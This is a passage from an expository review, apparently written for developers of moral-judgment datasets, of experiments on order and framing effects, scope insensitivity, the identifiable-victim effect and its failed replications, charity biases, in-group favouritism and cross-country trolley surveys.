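Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave people series of dilemmas in one order or the reverse. They concluded that order affected answers when the series consisted of versions of one dilemma, but had no major effect in two series that mixed different dilemmas. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, reanalysed the same data case by case and found an order effect in one of the mixed series. People had rated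 their agreement with the proposed act from −5 to +5. Agreement with the switch case averaged 2.9 when it came first, but 1.5 when it followed two cases in which a healthy person dies so that five patients can live. Ratings of those two cases hardly changed with the order. In the series of trolley versions, agreement with the switch case was also lower when it came after the footbridge case, while ratings of the footbridge case did not change. Each comparison included only 60 to 70 people.

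Other experiments had similar results. In a study by Lanteri and colleagues, which Wiegmann and colleagues review, 94% of people found it acceptable to pull the lever when they judged the switch case first, compared with 78% when they judged it after the footbridge case. Pushing the man was acceptable to 46% in one order and 48% in the other. Demaree-Cotton also lists a result for the loop case, in which the side track leads back to the main one and the trolley stops only because it hits the person there. After the footbridge case, 56% of people denied that redirecting the trolley was permissible, compared with 34% after the switch case.

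Wiegmann and colleagues then tried to make the effect as strong as possible. They gave 50 people five versions of the dilemma, each slightly different from the next, and asked whether the agent should act, on a scale from 1 to 6. Half the participants began with the switch case and ended with the footbridge case, and the other half did the reverse. The footbridge case averaged 2.16 in both orders. The switch case averaged 4.08 when it came first and 2.68 when it came last, and the share of people who disagreed with pulling the lever rose from 32% to 68%. Of the 20 people who began by disagreeing with pushing the man, 17 also disagreed with pulling the lever. Of the 17 who began by approving of pulling the lever, 11 disapproved of pushing the man.

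It is unclear why the influence runs in one direction. Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that people feel a need to justify a prohibition but not a permission. Someone who refuses to push the man may settle on a reason such as "you must not kill an innocent person", which also rules out pulling the lever. Someone who approves of pulling the lever seldom forms a principle that would apply to the bridge case. Alternatively, pushing a man may arouse a strong emotion that keeps that verdict steady and affects the next one. Their experiment could not distinguish between the two explanations. Demaree-Cotton also points out that it had only 25 people in each group, and that the word "should" may have prompted practical as well as moral considerations.

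*Wording effects in moral judgments* (O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2010) reports the same asymmetry in a much larger sample of 740 adults in the United States, who judged 15 cases online. Participants rated a statement of disapproval from 1 to 9, with higher numbers meaning harsher judgments. The combined average for the three trolley cases was 3.73 when the switch case came first and 4.90 when the footbridge case came first. The averages for each case, taken over all the terms of disapproval that O'Hara and colleagues used, show which cases account for the difference.

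| Case | Switch case first | Footbridge case first |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| Loop (always second) | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Footbridge | 5.1 | 5.5 |

Ratings of the loop case, which came directly after the footbridge case, shifted most, by about 0.7 of a standard deviation. Ratings of the switch case shifted by about 0.4 of a standard deviation, and ratings of the footbridge case by less than half a point on the scale.

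Judging a severe case first can also make ratings milder. O'Hara and colleagues also described a person's disgusting eating habits, in private in one version and in public in the other. People judged the public version more harshly, but their ratings of the two versions together were milder when the public version came first (3.46) than when the private one did (4.01). This is the opposite of the trolley result, where ratings moved towards the verdict on the worse case.

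### Which question the raters answer

O'Hara and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to compare the terms researchers use. Each participant judged all 15 cases with one of four adjectives, and half of the participants saw "morally" before the adjective. The average ratings were 5.81 for "wrong", 5.80 for "inappropriate", 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy". The largest gap is about a third of a point on a 9-point scale, less than a third of the gap that order produced in the trolley cases. Adding "morally" made the average slightly milder, 5.57 instead of 5.76, and most of this difference came from the cases about disgusting eating habits.

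The adjectives made a detectable difference in only some kinds of case, such as eating habits and acts without a victim, like consensual incest. Even there, no average crossed the midpoint of the scale, so the wording changed only the strength of the average judgment. O'Hara and colleagues conclude that studies using different terms are broadly comparable. They concede that everyone judged the 15 cases in nearly the same order, which may have hidden some differences. They also cite a meta-analysis by Holleman on survey questions, in which people were more willing to say they would not "allow" something than to say they would "forbid" it.

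Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, disagree with that conclusion. They argue that a small average difference can still be systematic, and they suspect that some terms make people think of the law. They gave 660 people dilemmas in which someone could do a lesser wrong to prevent a greater one. Some versions said the act was legal, and others said it carried four years in prison. The prison sentence made ratings harsher for every term, but the effect was nearly twice as large for "impermissible" as for any other. Raters asked whether an act is permissible may therefore be partly reporting what they think the law is.

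The same participants judged the lesser wrong more harshly when asked whether the agent "should" do it, or whether it was the "best action", than when asked about wrongness or blame. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal think the participants wanted to avoid looking cold and calculating. A simpler explanation is that people can tolerate an act without recommending it. Neither explanation fits a trolley study that Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal cite. In that study, by Gold and colleagues, more people said that someone should divert the trolley than said that diverting it was permissible. This result is odd, since anything a person should do is also permissible.

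Raters also answer differently when asked what they would do instead of what is acceptable. Liu and Liao (2019), in *Virtue and Moral Conduct*, had 578 students read six dilemmas, such as whether to smother one's own child to save a group of townspeople. The students were more willing to do these things (an average of 3.96 on a 9-point scale) than to call them morally acceptable (3.35). Every student answered both questions in succession, so some may have adjusted the second answer because of the first. In two further experiments, "would you" questions made answers depend more on the outcome and less on moral rules. A dataset of what people say they would do can therefore differ from a dataset of what they judge acceptable, even if the same people supply both.

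In a 2014 experiment, Albert Costa, Boaz Keysar and colleagues found that people were more willing to push the man off the footbridge when they read the dilemma in a foreign language than in their native one. They attributed the difference to the weaker emotion that a foreign language arouses. Reading in a foreign language made no comparable difference to the switch case, which few people find upsetting. The finding matters for any project whose raters work in a second language, as many crowdworkers do when the task is in English.

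These influences affect answers to some questions less than others. James Andow asked people whether a particular fact counts for or against an act, instead of whether the act is permissible, and the order of the cases made little or no difference. But in one of his experiments, only 72% of people agreed that the death of an innocent bystander counts against pushing him. Dabbagh (2021), in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, suspected that the others had taken the question to be about the act as a whole. He repeated the experiment with a clearer question, and agreement rose to about 90%, as high as the share of people who correctly worked out which of three men was the shortest. A developer who asks this kind of question learns which considerations count but not how raters weigh them against each other.

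### Whether equivalent descriptions really are equivalent

Calling these effects errors assumes that the two descriptions tell the reader the same thing. The psychologists Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson, and later Shlomi Sher and McKenzie, questioned this. A speaker chooses between two descriptions for a reason, and a listener can learn something from the choice. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full than if it used to be empty. Someone who hears "half empty" and infers that the glass was once full is reasoning well, although "half full" describes the same amount of water. On this view, logically equivalent descriptions can convey different information, so responding to them differently need not be a mistake. For example, a patient might reasonably take a surgeon's talk of survival rates as a recommendation.

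The disease problem has a further weakness of this kind, because it describes the certain programme only in part. The first version mentions only the 200 people who live and the second only the 400 who die, whereas the gamble accounts for everyone in both versions. A reader who takes "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200", and "400 people will die" to mean "at least 400", has a good reason to prefer the certain programme in the first version and the gamble in the second.

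McDonald and colleagues reply that critics have to make this objection case by case, and that different answers to truly equivalent descriptions would still show unreliable judgment. They add that the objection does not change the measured size of any effect. These points are fair, but they leave open how many of their 146 experiments the objection would remove. That question is serious because the disease problem dominates the set. The objection does not apply to order effects, because the earlier case is not part of the later one.

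The objection is strongest when the wording changes who acts. In a trolley experiment by Nadelhoffer and Feltz, 90% of people judged it permissible for "John" to kill one person to save five, but only 65% did when "you" replaced "John". Demaree-Cotton doubts that this counts as a framing effect, because readers know a lot about their own motives, feelings and abilities but nothing about John's, and that knowledge could legitimately affect their judgment.

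Even when the wording leaks information about the writer, people who collect labels still have a problem, though its cause may be different. As with question terms that differ in meaning, the developer may have mistakenly treated two slightly different cases as one. Sometimes the label should reflect what raters infer from the wording. A man who writes that he dumped his mother in a nursing home reveals an attitude that he would not reveal by writing that he found her a place in one, so a model that treats the two sentences differently may have learned something about him. But if a researcher or a program chose the verb while producing variants of a story, the verb reveals no such attitude, and the average verdict still changes.

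### When every rater sees the same text

Valence framing is the clearest candidate for a shared bias, because experiments show that it shifts the average judgment of people who read the same description. The average effect is modest, and its size on any particular text is hard to predict. It will reverse a majority label mainly when raters are nearly evenly split. Demaree-Cotton notes that framing effects outside ethics shrink or vanish when people hold strong attitudes, and she expects the same of familiar moral questions. The ETHICS team discarded stories on which raters disagreed a lot, so that dataset should have fewer reversed labels than a collection of dilemmas.

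A project normally asks all its raters the same question about every case, so they share the effect of its wording. Choosing "wrong" over "blameworthy" would move the average by a fraction of a point. In Liu and Liao's experiment, asking "would you do it?" instead of "is it acceptable?" moved the average by 0.6 of a point towards more sacrifice. Reading in a foreign language biases the whole crowd only if most raters are working in a second language. In a mixed crowd, it shifts the average in proportion to their share.

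Giving each rater a different random order turns an order effect into noise only if earlier cases raise ratings as often as they lower them, and in the trolley experiments they shifted ratings in one direction. Wiegmann and colleagues used two groups of equal size, one for each order, so the groups' combined average shows how a crowd would have rated a case if half its members had seen each order. For the switch case, that average is 3.38, just below the scale's midpoint of 3.5, while 20 other people who judged the case on its own gave it an average of 4.45. Having half the raters judge the bridge case before the switch case was enough to move the average from approval to slight disapproval.

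## Experiments that change the number or the identity of the victims

Both descriptions of the disease problem reported the same facts, so the gap between the groups came from the wording. Experiments on scope insensitivity change a fact, the number of victims. One group reads about 2,000 victims and another about 200,000, and the researcher checks whether their answers differ as they should. In the notation used earlier, the two averages are c₁ + b₁ and c₂ + b₂, and c no longer cancels. Equal answers are clearly a mistake only when the question is how bad the event was. Most of these experiments instead ask how much a person would give, and as with the donor who gives twenty euros after any flood, equal amounts are not clearly a mistake.

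### A hundred times as many birds

Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1993), in *Measuring Natural Resource Damages With Contingent Valuation*, asked people how much their household would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. Each person was given only one number of birds that the nets would save. The average amount people would pay was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. A hundredfold increase in birds raised the average by a tenth, and surveying more people would only have measured that small rise more precisely.

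The questionnaire may have contributed to the result because it also described the birds as a share of their population. Even 200,000 birds came to only about 2%, so anyone who considered the share saw three small percentages. Surveys about other goods have often found that people offer more money for larger quantities, though the increase is usually much less than proportional.

Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, directly studied how judgments depend on the share of threatened people who are saved. Participants considered a programme that would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp in Rwanda more worthwhile when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. In another task, people set the smallest number of lives that a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the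 disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000.

Someone who counted only lives would have answered 9,000 both times. Someone who looked only at the share would have asked for 60% of the threatened group both times, which is 174,000 lives in the larger group. The median answer is much closer to the second. Later papers cite a 2021 replication by Ignazio Ziano, Gilad Feldman and colleagues as a reason for caution about the finding.

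### What each explanation predicts for a crowd

Kahneman and colleagues explained the bird result by proposing that readers picture a prototype, one typical victim such as an exhausted bird with oil in its feathers, and turn the strength of their feeling about it into a sum of money, so the number of birds does not affect the sum. If every rater does this, the average is the same for any number of victims.

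Other researchers propose that people register the number of victims but respond less and less to each additional one, as in prospect theory. If the response grows with the square root of the number, a hundred times as many victims produce a response ten times as strong. Average ratings would then rank disasters correctly but understate the differences between them. This can't fully explain the bird results, because a square root would have raised the offer from $80 to $800.

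A third proposal is that people respond to the share of a group that is saved instead of the number saved. A percentage is easy to judge because it runs from 0 to 100, but few people know whether 4,500 is a lot. On this view, the average rating depends on which group the text mentions, and a crowd can prefer the programme that saves fewer people if they make up a larger share of their group.

Finally, concern may peak at one victim and then decline, a pattern that psychologists call compassion fade.

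| Explanation | Average response when victims increase a hundredfold | Order of a small and a large disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Mental prototype | Unchanged | Left to noise |
| Flattening response (square root) | Ten times as strong | Correct |
| Share of a group | Depends on the size of the group mentioned | Can be reversed |
| Compassion fade | Weaker | Reversed |

Real crowds probably mix these habits, and which habit shows in the result depends on how a developer records and combines the answers. Suppose nine raters in ten ignore the number of victims and offer $10 for any disaster, while the tenth raises the offer in proportion to the number. If the number of victims rises a hundredfold, the tenth rater's offer goes from $10 to $1,000, which raises the mean from $10 to $109 but leaves the median at $10. Now suppose the same people rate how bad the two disasters are on a scale from 1 to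 9, and all of them give the smaller one a 6. The tenth rater can give the larger one no more than a 9, so the mean rises only to 6.3. A short scale can therefore make a crowd look insensitive to number even when some of its members are not.

### One child, two children, eight children

The main evidence that concern declines as the number of victims grows comes from Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014), in *Compassion Fade*. They gave 208 Swedish students a charity appeal with a photograph and a short story. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl threatened with hunger, some about Moussa, a nine-year-old boy, and some about both. The students said how much they would give, up to 70 Swedish crowns, and the average was 37.7 crowns for one child and 26.3 for two.

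A second group of 168 students had just earned 70 crowns and could put real coins in an envelope. The gap shrank to 3 crowns (24.5 against 21.5) and was significant only in a one-sided test, which ignores a possible difference in the other direction. In a third experiment, 107 students each saw appeals for one, two and eight children, and gave 24.9, 23.4 and 21.3 crowns on average. Sensors on their cheeks recorded the activity of the muscle that pulls the mouth into a smile. The activity was strongest for a single child, which Västfjäll and colleagues take as a sign of warm feeling that weakens as the number of children grows.

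They argue that donations decline because people can picture a single person as a unit and attach feelings to that person, but cannot do so with a collection of strangers. If so, presenting several children as a unit should restore donations, and a further experiment with 131 students tested this. Hypothetical gifts averaged 31.8 crowns for one child, 25.9 for two unrelated children and 20.0 for eight. When the same children appeared together in one photograph as a family, the averages were 32.9 for two and 32.1 for eight.

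In the family version, gifts no longer fell as the number of victims grew, but they did not rise either. Eight siblings received about as much as one child, or roughly 4 crowns each. The experiments support the claim that gifts fail to rise with the number of victims more strongly than the claim that they fall, because the fall with real money was small and each of the five groups in the family experiment had only about 26 students.

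### A girl called Rokia

The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that the death of a particular person arouses "anxiety and sentiment, guilt and awe", and that most of these feelings disappear when the deaths are statistical. The usual example is Jessica McClure, a small child who fell into a well in Texas. The public gave her family more than $700,000.

A child trapped in a well differs from a road-safety statistic in many ways at once. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, tested four of them as explanations: a named victim is more vivid, is certain to suffer, has already met with the misfortune, and makes up the whole group at risk. Only the last received strong support. Saving the one child in the well means saving 100% of the victims, so the identifiable-victim effect might just be another case of people responding to the share of victims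 saved.

In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) tested whether people give more to an identified victim even when they learn nothing about that person. In their laboratory experiment, 76 students received $10 each, and half of them then lost it by drawing a card. Each student who had kept the money could share it with one who had lost it. Some drew their partner's number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards. Those who drew the number first gave $3.42 on average, and those who drew it afterwards gave $2.12.

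Another experiment tested the same idea with 234 people in Pittsburgh, who could give up to $5 towards a house for a poor family. Gifts averaged $2.93 when the letter said the charity had already chosen the family from a list, and $2.33 when it said the charity would choose one.

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, compared donations to one identified victim with donations to statistical victims. They paid 121 people on a university campus $5 each to complete a survey and gave each a donation request from Save the Children. One version showed a photograph of a girl named Rokia and described her poverty in Mali. The other gave statistics, such as the more than 11 million Ethiopians who needed food. Donations averaged $2.83 for Rokia and $1.17 for the statistical victims.

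Half of the participants had first read a short account of the effect, with Baby Jessica as the example. Reading it cut the average gift to Rokia to $1.36 and left the average gift to the statistical victims almost unchanged, at $1.26. In another experiment, people who had just worked through arithmetic problems gave Rokia less than people who had just written down their feelings about words such as "baby", but gifts to the statistical victims did not depend on the exercise. Small and colleagues conclude that sympathy drives the larger gift, and that deliberate thought weakens sympathy but does not create it for victims who never aroused it.

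Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, asked whether identification also helps groups. They told 247 students in Jerusalem about one sick child, or eight, who would die unless someone raised 1.5 million shekels for a new drug. The sum was the same for one child as for eight, and the drug would save all eight or none, which kept the share constant. These are the average amounts, in shekels, that students said they would give:

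| Information about the victims | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 44 |
| Age, name and picture | 84 | 43 |

The details nearly doubled gifts to one child but did not raise gifts to the group of children. However, answers varied greatly between students, and with only about 30 students in each group, a few generous answers could shift an average a long way. A version that gave only the single child's age produced the lowest figure of all, 26. An experiment with real money had a similar result, with 78 students giving an average of 6.4 shekels to one identified child and 3.2 to eight identified children. Kogut and Ritov link the pattern to distress, which students reported most strongly for the single identified child. They also note that, across all the versions, people gave about as much for one child as for eight, which they call quantity neglect.

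### What happened when others repeated the studies

Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis *The Identifiable Victim Effect* (2016) combined 41 results from 22 experiments. The average correlation between identifying a victim and giving was 0.05, a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. The three studies best able to detect an effect found almost nothing, and one of them, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of 0.004. Researchers have still cited the meta-analysis as confirmation that identified people receive more.

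If an effect of that average size carried over to moral verdicts, it would shift an otherwise evenly split crowd to 52–48 in one version of a case and 48–52 in the other. With a thousand raters, the two versions would usually get opposite majority labels, so it matters considerably whether the true effect is small or zero.

Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed Lee and Feeley's data by averaging over several statistical models, giving more weight to those that fit the data better. Some models assume an effect, some assume none, and some allow for selective publication. The estimated correlation fell to 0.002, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.004. The data were about 15 times as probable if there was no effect as if there was one. With a correlation of 0.002, identifying the victim would change the verdict of one or two raters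 in a thousand.

Maier and colleagues also repeated the comparison between an identified child and statistical victims in a preregistered study with hypothetical donations. They measured the effect as ηp², the share of the variation in donations that identification explains after setting aside the experiment's other factors. It was 0.06 in the original study and 0.000 in the replication, with an interval that reached only 0.003. FORRT's page on *Sympathy and callousness*, in an online atlas of replications, lists the attempt as failed.

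*Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with the sick children, using the same photographs and most of the same text. The participants were 2,003 Americans recruited online, compared with 112 students in the original. A single identified child received no more than a single unidentified one. The combination of being alone and being identified explained 6.2% of the variation in the original study and none in the replication.

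The replication's $5 cap on donations is a weakness because it hides differences among generous people. Participants imagined that they had earned $5 and chose to give a whole number of dollars from 0 to 5. The average was about $3, and in one condition more than a third chose the maximum. The Jerusalem students, by contrast, could name any sum.

*Giving (in) to help an identified person* (Vu, Molho and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments that avoid two of these objections. They used real money and real children from a charity's list, and a journal reviewed the plan before data collection. The 3,671 participants chose between an option that was better for themselves and one that was better for a child. One experiment varied whether the child had already been chosen, much as in the Pittsburgh letters. In the other, half of the participants saw the child's name, age, gender, nationality and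 photograph. When people knew what their choice would do, neither kind of identification raised the share who helped the child.

None of the three replications copied its original exactly, and the effect may still exist for some donors, some pictures or unlimited sums. But it was absent in the two American studies, whose participants were online workers of the kind that moral datasets rely on for labels.

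Majumder and colleagues found that people were willing to give about the same for one child as for eight, whether or not they saw names and faces. Quantity neglect therefore replicated, but the effect of identification did not. Compassion fade did not replicate either, since people were willing to give no less for the group of eight than for one child.

### Charity biases that held up

Some findings in this field have replicated. Chan and Feldman (2025), in *Factors impacting effective altruism*, followed a registered plan to repeat four older studies of how people divide money between charities, with 1,403 Americans. They set out five hypotheses and concluded that the replication succeeded, though they had reservations about whether the result on taxes was valid.

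In one question, two charities both prevent five deaths for every $1,000 they receive, but one spends $200 of that on advertising and the other $100. On average, participants gave 75% of the money to the charity that spent less on advertising, although either charity would have saved as many lives with it. In another question, the charities would be equally effective with new money, but one had been more expensive in the past, and participants preferred the other. The effect sizes for these two preferences were 0.70 and 0.59, larger than the average for valence framing. Participants also favoured children in their own country.

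People also split donations between charities when giving everything to one would save more lives. In one item, charity A could save a life for $10,000 and charity B for $12,500, and both helped people with the same problems. Participants gave B an average of 19% of the money. Out of $100,000, that split saves about 9.6 lives, while giving everything to A saves 10. The effect size for this item is 0.76, but the loss of life is small, and Chan and Feldman calculated the effect against a baseline of zero. Because nobody can give B less than zero, careless participants who click at random raise the average instead of cancelling each other out.

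When the correct label is at the end of a rating scale, individual mistakes can only move the average in one direction, so they bias it even if no rater has a systematic tendency. If a case deserves the lowest possible rating, a few inattentive raters will raise the average slightly above it.

### An effect in the textbook may be absent from the labels

The identifiable-victim effect has a famous example, a plausible mechanism and several confirming experiments. A developer who read only the literature up to 2007 might have concluded that moral labels overstate the wrong done to named victims, and corrected the labels. If the raters had no such bias, taking half a point off the rating of every act that harms a named person would introduce one, with b at minus half a point for those cases, and adding raters would not reveal the mistake.

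Other published findings also often fail to replicate. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) applied thirteen definitions of successful replication to a large set of positive findings. The success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the definition, with a median of 49.3%. For research on charitable giving, UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* reports that fewer than 1% of publications are replications, and that about 60% of those reached the same conclusion as the original. It is therefore better to test a dataset for a published bias than to assume the bias is there.

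A developer can test the effect of naming a victim with the same between-subjects comparison used for wording, including the name in only one version. The same design can test the number of victims, but the developer must first decide how much the answer should change with the number.

### Why researchers measure gifts, and what gifts leave out

Donations suit experimenters because money is a finer measure than a verdict and a real gift costs the participant something. A questionnaire about right and wrong would also not have told charities what works, or answered Schelling and other economists who were asking how much a society should spend to prevent a death.

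But a gift depends on more than how bad the donor thinks the situation is. It also depends on how much money she has, whether she trusts the charity, and whether she thinks her $5 will make any difference. Small and colleagues admit that some people may give little to millions of hungry strangers because the gift seems too small to matter. Those people might well consider the famine the worst thing in the news. The experiments also usually cap the gift at the amount the participant has just earned, so nobody can give eight times as much to eight children.

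The same experiments also asked a few questions closer to moral judgment, and identifying the victim had little effect on the answers, even in the original work. Participants in the first Rokia experiment rated how strongly they felt a moral responsibility to help and how appropriate it was to give. Identification did not significantly change either rating, although it more than doubled donations among people who had not read about the effect. Majumder's participants also rated their moral responsibility, and neither naming a victim nor reducing the number of victims affected their ratings. In the Swedish family experiment, students rated the need of one child and of eight unrelated children about equally (3.0 and 2.9 on a 5-point scale), although their gifts differed by more than a third.

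Gifts can therefore change while the moral judgment stays the same. The opposite is also possible, but the evidence for it is thin. Västfjäll and colleagues asked 559 students at the University of Oregon to advise a civil defence committee on a leaking chemical train. Plan A had equal chances of losing 60 or 40 lives, and Plan B had equal chances of losing 150 lives or none. About half of the students chose B, even though its expected loss was 75 lives against 50 for A. Other students read that either 150 people or one would die under Plan B, the one being a chemical engineer called John Davis, whose portrait they saw. Only 34% of them chose B. The extra death in the better outcome added half a life to B's expected loss and changed the choices of about one student in six.

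This is a judgment about policy, and the shift would turn a tied vote into a clear majority, but it does not show that the name mattered. Many students said they were attracted to B by the chance of no deaths, and the version with John Davis removed that chance. The experiment had no version with one unnamed victim, so the effect of the portrait can't be separated from the effect of losing that chance. With three named engineers, 40% chose B, a slight rise, although concern for three lives should have produced a fall.

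Chan and Feldman came closest to asking for a moral verdict when they asked people for "the right allocation" and told them to ignore their own feelings. People still preferred the thriftier charity, but the effect size was 0.41 in that study, compared with about 0.85 in the two that asked people how much they would allocate. The response scales also differed, so the change in question may not explain the whole drop. Still, the drop suggests that effect sizes from donation studies are larger than those a developer would find in moral verdicts.

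Scope insensitivity is likely but unmeasured in the labels of an everyday moral dataset. The experiments are weak evidence on whether raters condemn a landlord who ignores a gas leak more harshly when forty tenants live in the building than when four do. Most participants also saw only one option at a time, and some of these effects weaken when people judge options side by side. Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues (2014) found in *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* that this happens to the preference for charities with low overheads.

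### Duties to the person at hand

On some moral views, some of these responses are not mistakes. One defence appeals to the duty of rescue. Suppose a collapse traps a miner, and the company can either pay to dig him out or spend the same sum on equipment that lowers the yearly risk of death by one in a thousand for each of 5,000 miners. The equipment would save an average of five lives a year. But without the rescue the trapped miner would lose his life, while without the equipment each of the others would miss only a one-in-a-thousand reduction in risk. Someone who thinks that claims should be compared one person at a time will conclude that the trapped miner has the strongest claim and that the company should rescue him.

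Critics answer that five miners will die without the equipment, and that each will lose as much as the trapped man. Nobody knows their names yet, but that does not reduce their loss. Reasonable people have long disagreed about this, so a developer should not treat a preference for rescue as an error.

A duty to rescue a person at hand covers few of the experiments, however. Rokia was no closer to the donors than the other hungry people in the appeal, and her danger was no more immediate. All the Pittsburgh families were on the same waiting list, and the one the charity had already chosen was no needier than the one it was about to choose, so the duty can't explain why anyone would give more to the first.

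The other defence, the one that excuses the twenty-euro donor, is that a donor's duty may be to contribute something and not to match the need. Small and colleagues partly accept this. They say there is no correct sum to give to a person in need, so nobody can say that donors give too much to Rokia or too little to the others, but they fault donors for being inconsistent. They add that an inefficient gift may be the best available, since many donors would give nothing without a child on the poster. That argument assumes that the child brings in extra money, which the replications now cast doubt on.

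A donor's freedom to decide how much to give does not extend to every choice about where the money goes. If her twenty euros would feed one child through one charity or eight through another, the limit on her duty gives her no reason to choose the first. She may have another reason, such as a tie to that child.

An institution has almost none of this freedom. A health ministry that can fund only one of two equally priced vaccination programmes is spending other people's money on their behalf. If one programme would prevent 200 deaths and the other 20,000, then before anyone knows who will fall ill, each citizen has a far better chance of survival under the second. The ministry could not justify treating the two as equally good by pointing out that private donors may give as they like. The rescue argument would not justify it either, because none of the people at risk is trapped yet.

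A developer who wants labels for the ministry's decision would therefore need to ask raters about that decision. People asked "How much would you give?" answer with a freedom that the ministry lacks, and a model trained on their answers could apply their indifference to number to a choice where it is impermissible under almost every moral view.

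## Surveys and games across countries: favouritism towards one's own group

If the health ministry's two programmes would prevent equally many deaths, one among citizens and the other among recent immigrants, raters who are citizens may prefer the first only because it helps their own group. Researchers often measure this tendency with games in which a player can give money to someone from their own group or to an outsider.

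### Extra generosity towards insiders

*In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) combined the results of many experiments and found that people are more generous to members of their own group, with an average effect size (d) of 0.32. The effect was smaller in dictator games (0.19), where one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say, so the giver gets nothing back. It was larger in social dilemmas (0.42), where each player's earnings depend on what both do. The favouritism came from extra generosity towards insiders rather than a wish to treat outsiders badly.

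Players in a social dilemma may give more to insiders because they expect more from them in return, which is a practical reason rather than a moral one. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, a review of research on economic games, finds it unclear how much of the effect comes from these expectations and how much from caring more about insiders. A rater gets nothing back from the person in the story, just as a giver in the dictator game gets nothing back from the recipient, so that game is probably the better guide to moral labels. Its effect of 0.19 is close to the 0.22 that McDonald and colleagues found for valence framing after they corrected for unpublished studies.

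Romano, Sutter and colleagues ran one game with 18,411 people from an online panel for *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (2021). Each player had 10 units of money and could give any number of them to a partner, who received double. If both gave everything, each ended with 20 units, and if both kept everything, each ended with 10. But a player earned more by giving less, whatever the partner did. Everyone made 12 decisions, each with a new partner and without learning what earlier partners had done. Four partners came from the player's own country, four from other countries, and four had no stated nationality.

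People gave more to compatriots in all 42 countries, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. The average d was 0.22, somewhat below the 0.27 that the earlier meta-analysis found for experiments in which each person was paired with both kinds of partner. Country averages ranged from 0.05 in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela, but with about 400 people in most countries, part of that range is chance. Neither the rule of law nor religiosity predicted where people favoured compatriots more. Most players decided about imaginary money, but paying some players in Brazil, India and Poland real money made no detectable difference to favouritism.

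In half of the decisions, players knew that their choices would appear online under a pseudonym. They gave more to everyone in those rounds, but did not favour compatriots any more than they did in private. This counts against the theory that people favour insiders to gain a good reputation within their group. As in the meta-analysis, they favoured compatriots and did not penalise foreigners.

Favouritism varied far more between individuals than between countries, with a standard deviation of 1.25 within countries and 0.13 between them. Someone's nationality is therefore a guide to which group they are likely to favour, but tells us very little about how strongly. Favouritism was slightly stronger among men and slightly weaker among people with more education. Generosity towards partners in general did vary between countries. Players gave away 34% of their money in Japan and 49% in Bolivia.

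### Moral dilemmas in dozens of countries

The games measure giving. The largest cross-country surveys of moral judgment ask who should live or die, usually among strangers, so they do not measure favouritism towards the rater's own nation or family. They do show which other moral tendencies people share across countries.

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected almost 40 million decisions from about 2.3 million website visitors. Each screen showed a self-driving car about to crash, and the visitor chose which of two groups the car should spare. The website varied nine features of the accident, including the age, sex and number of the characters. Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. Among visitors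 who answered questions about themselves, none of the nine preferences reversed with age, sex, education, income, politics or religion.

The preferences varied in strength by country. Awad's team sorted 130 countries into three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and Indonesia, and much stronger in the Southern one, which includes Latin America and France. Visitors from the Southern cluster had a weaker preference for humans over pets. People from countries with more economic inequality treated high-status and low-status characters more unequally.

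Every visitor to the website also had to choose one group over the other. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that this format produced some of the preferences, and tested it on about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain. Among those who had to choose, as on the website, 87.7% would save women over men. When others could also choose to treat both groups equally, 97.9% did. The forced choices closely matched the website's worldwide results, so more visitors would only have made the answer to the forced-choice question more precise. The preference for women looks like a shared bias caused by the question, although Bigman and Gray tested only two Western countries.

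Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, used the same website to present three trolley cases, which 70,000 people judged in random order. In every country, people accepted the sacrifice most often in the switch case, less often in the loop case and least often in the footbridge case. The country averages were 81%, 72% and 51%. Acceptance varied a great deal between countries, and people in China and Japan accepted sacrifice much less often than people in the United States. Acceptance was higher in countries where people can easily form new relationships. Awad and colleagues suggest that where friends are hard to replace, people avoid opinions that make them seem untrustworthy, such as approving of a sacrifice.

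Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, studied 27,502 people in 45 countries. In all three clusters of countries, people judged sacrificing one person to save others less acceptable when the agent killed with physical effort, such as a push. On a scale from 1 to 9, the drop was 0.6 of a point in the Western cluster, 0.85 in the Eastern and 1.1 in the Southern. Another finding from the United States, that force matters more when the victim's death is the means of saving the others, held up in Western countries. The evidence from the other two clusters was inconclusive, partly because the main analysis had 323 people in the Eastern cluster and 690 in the Southern, against a planned 1,800 in each.

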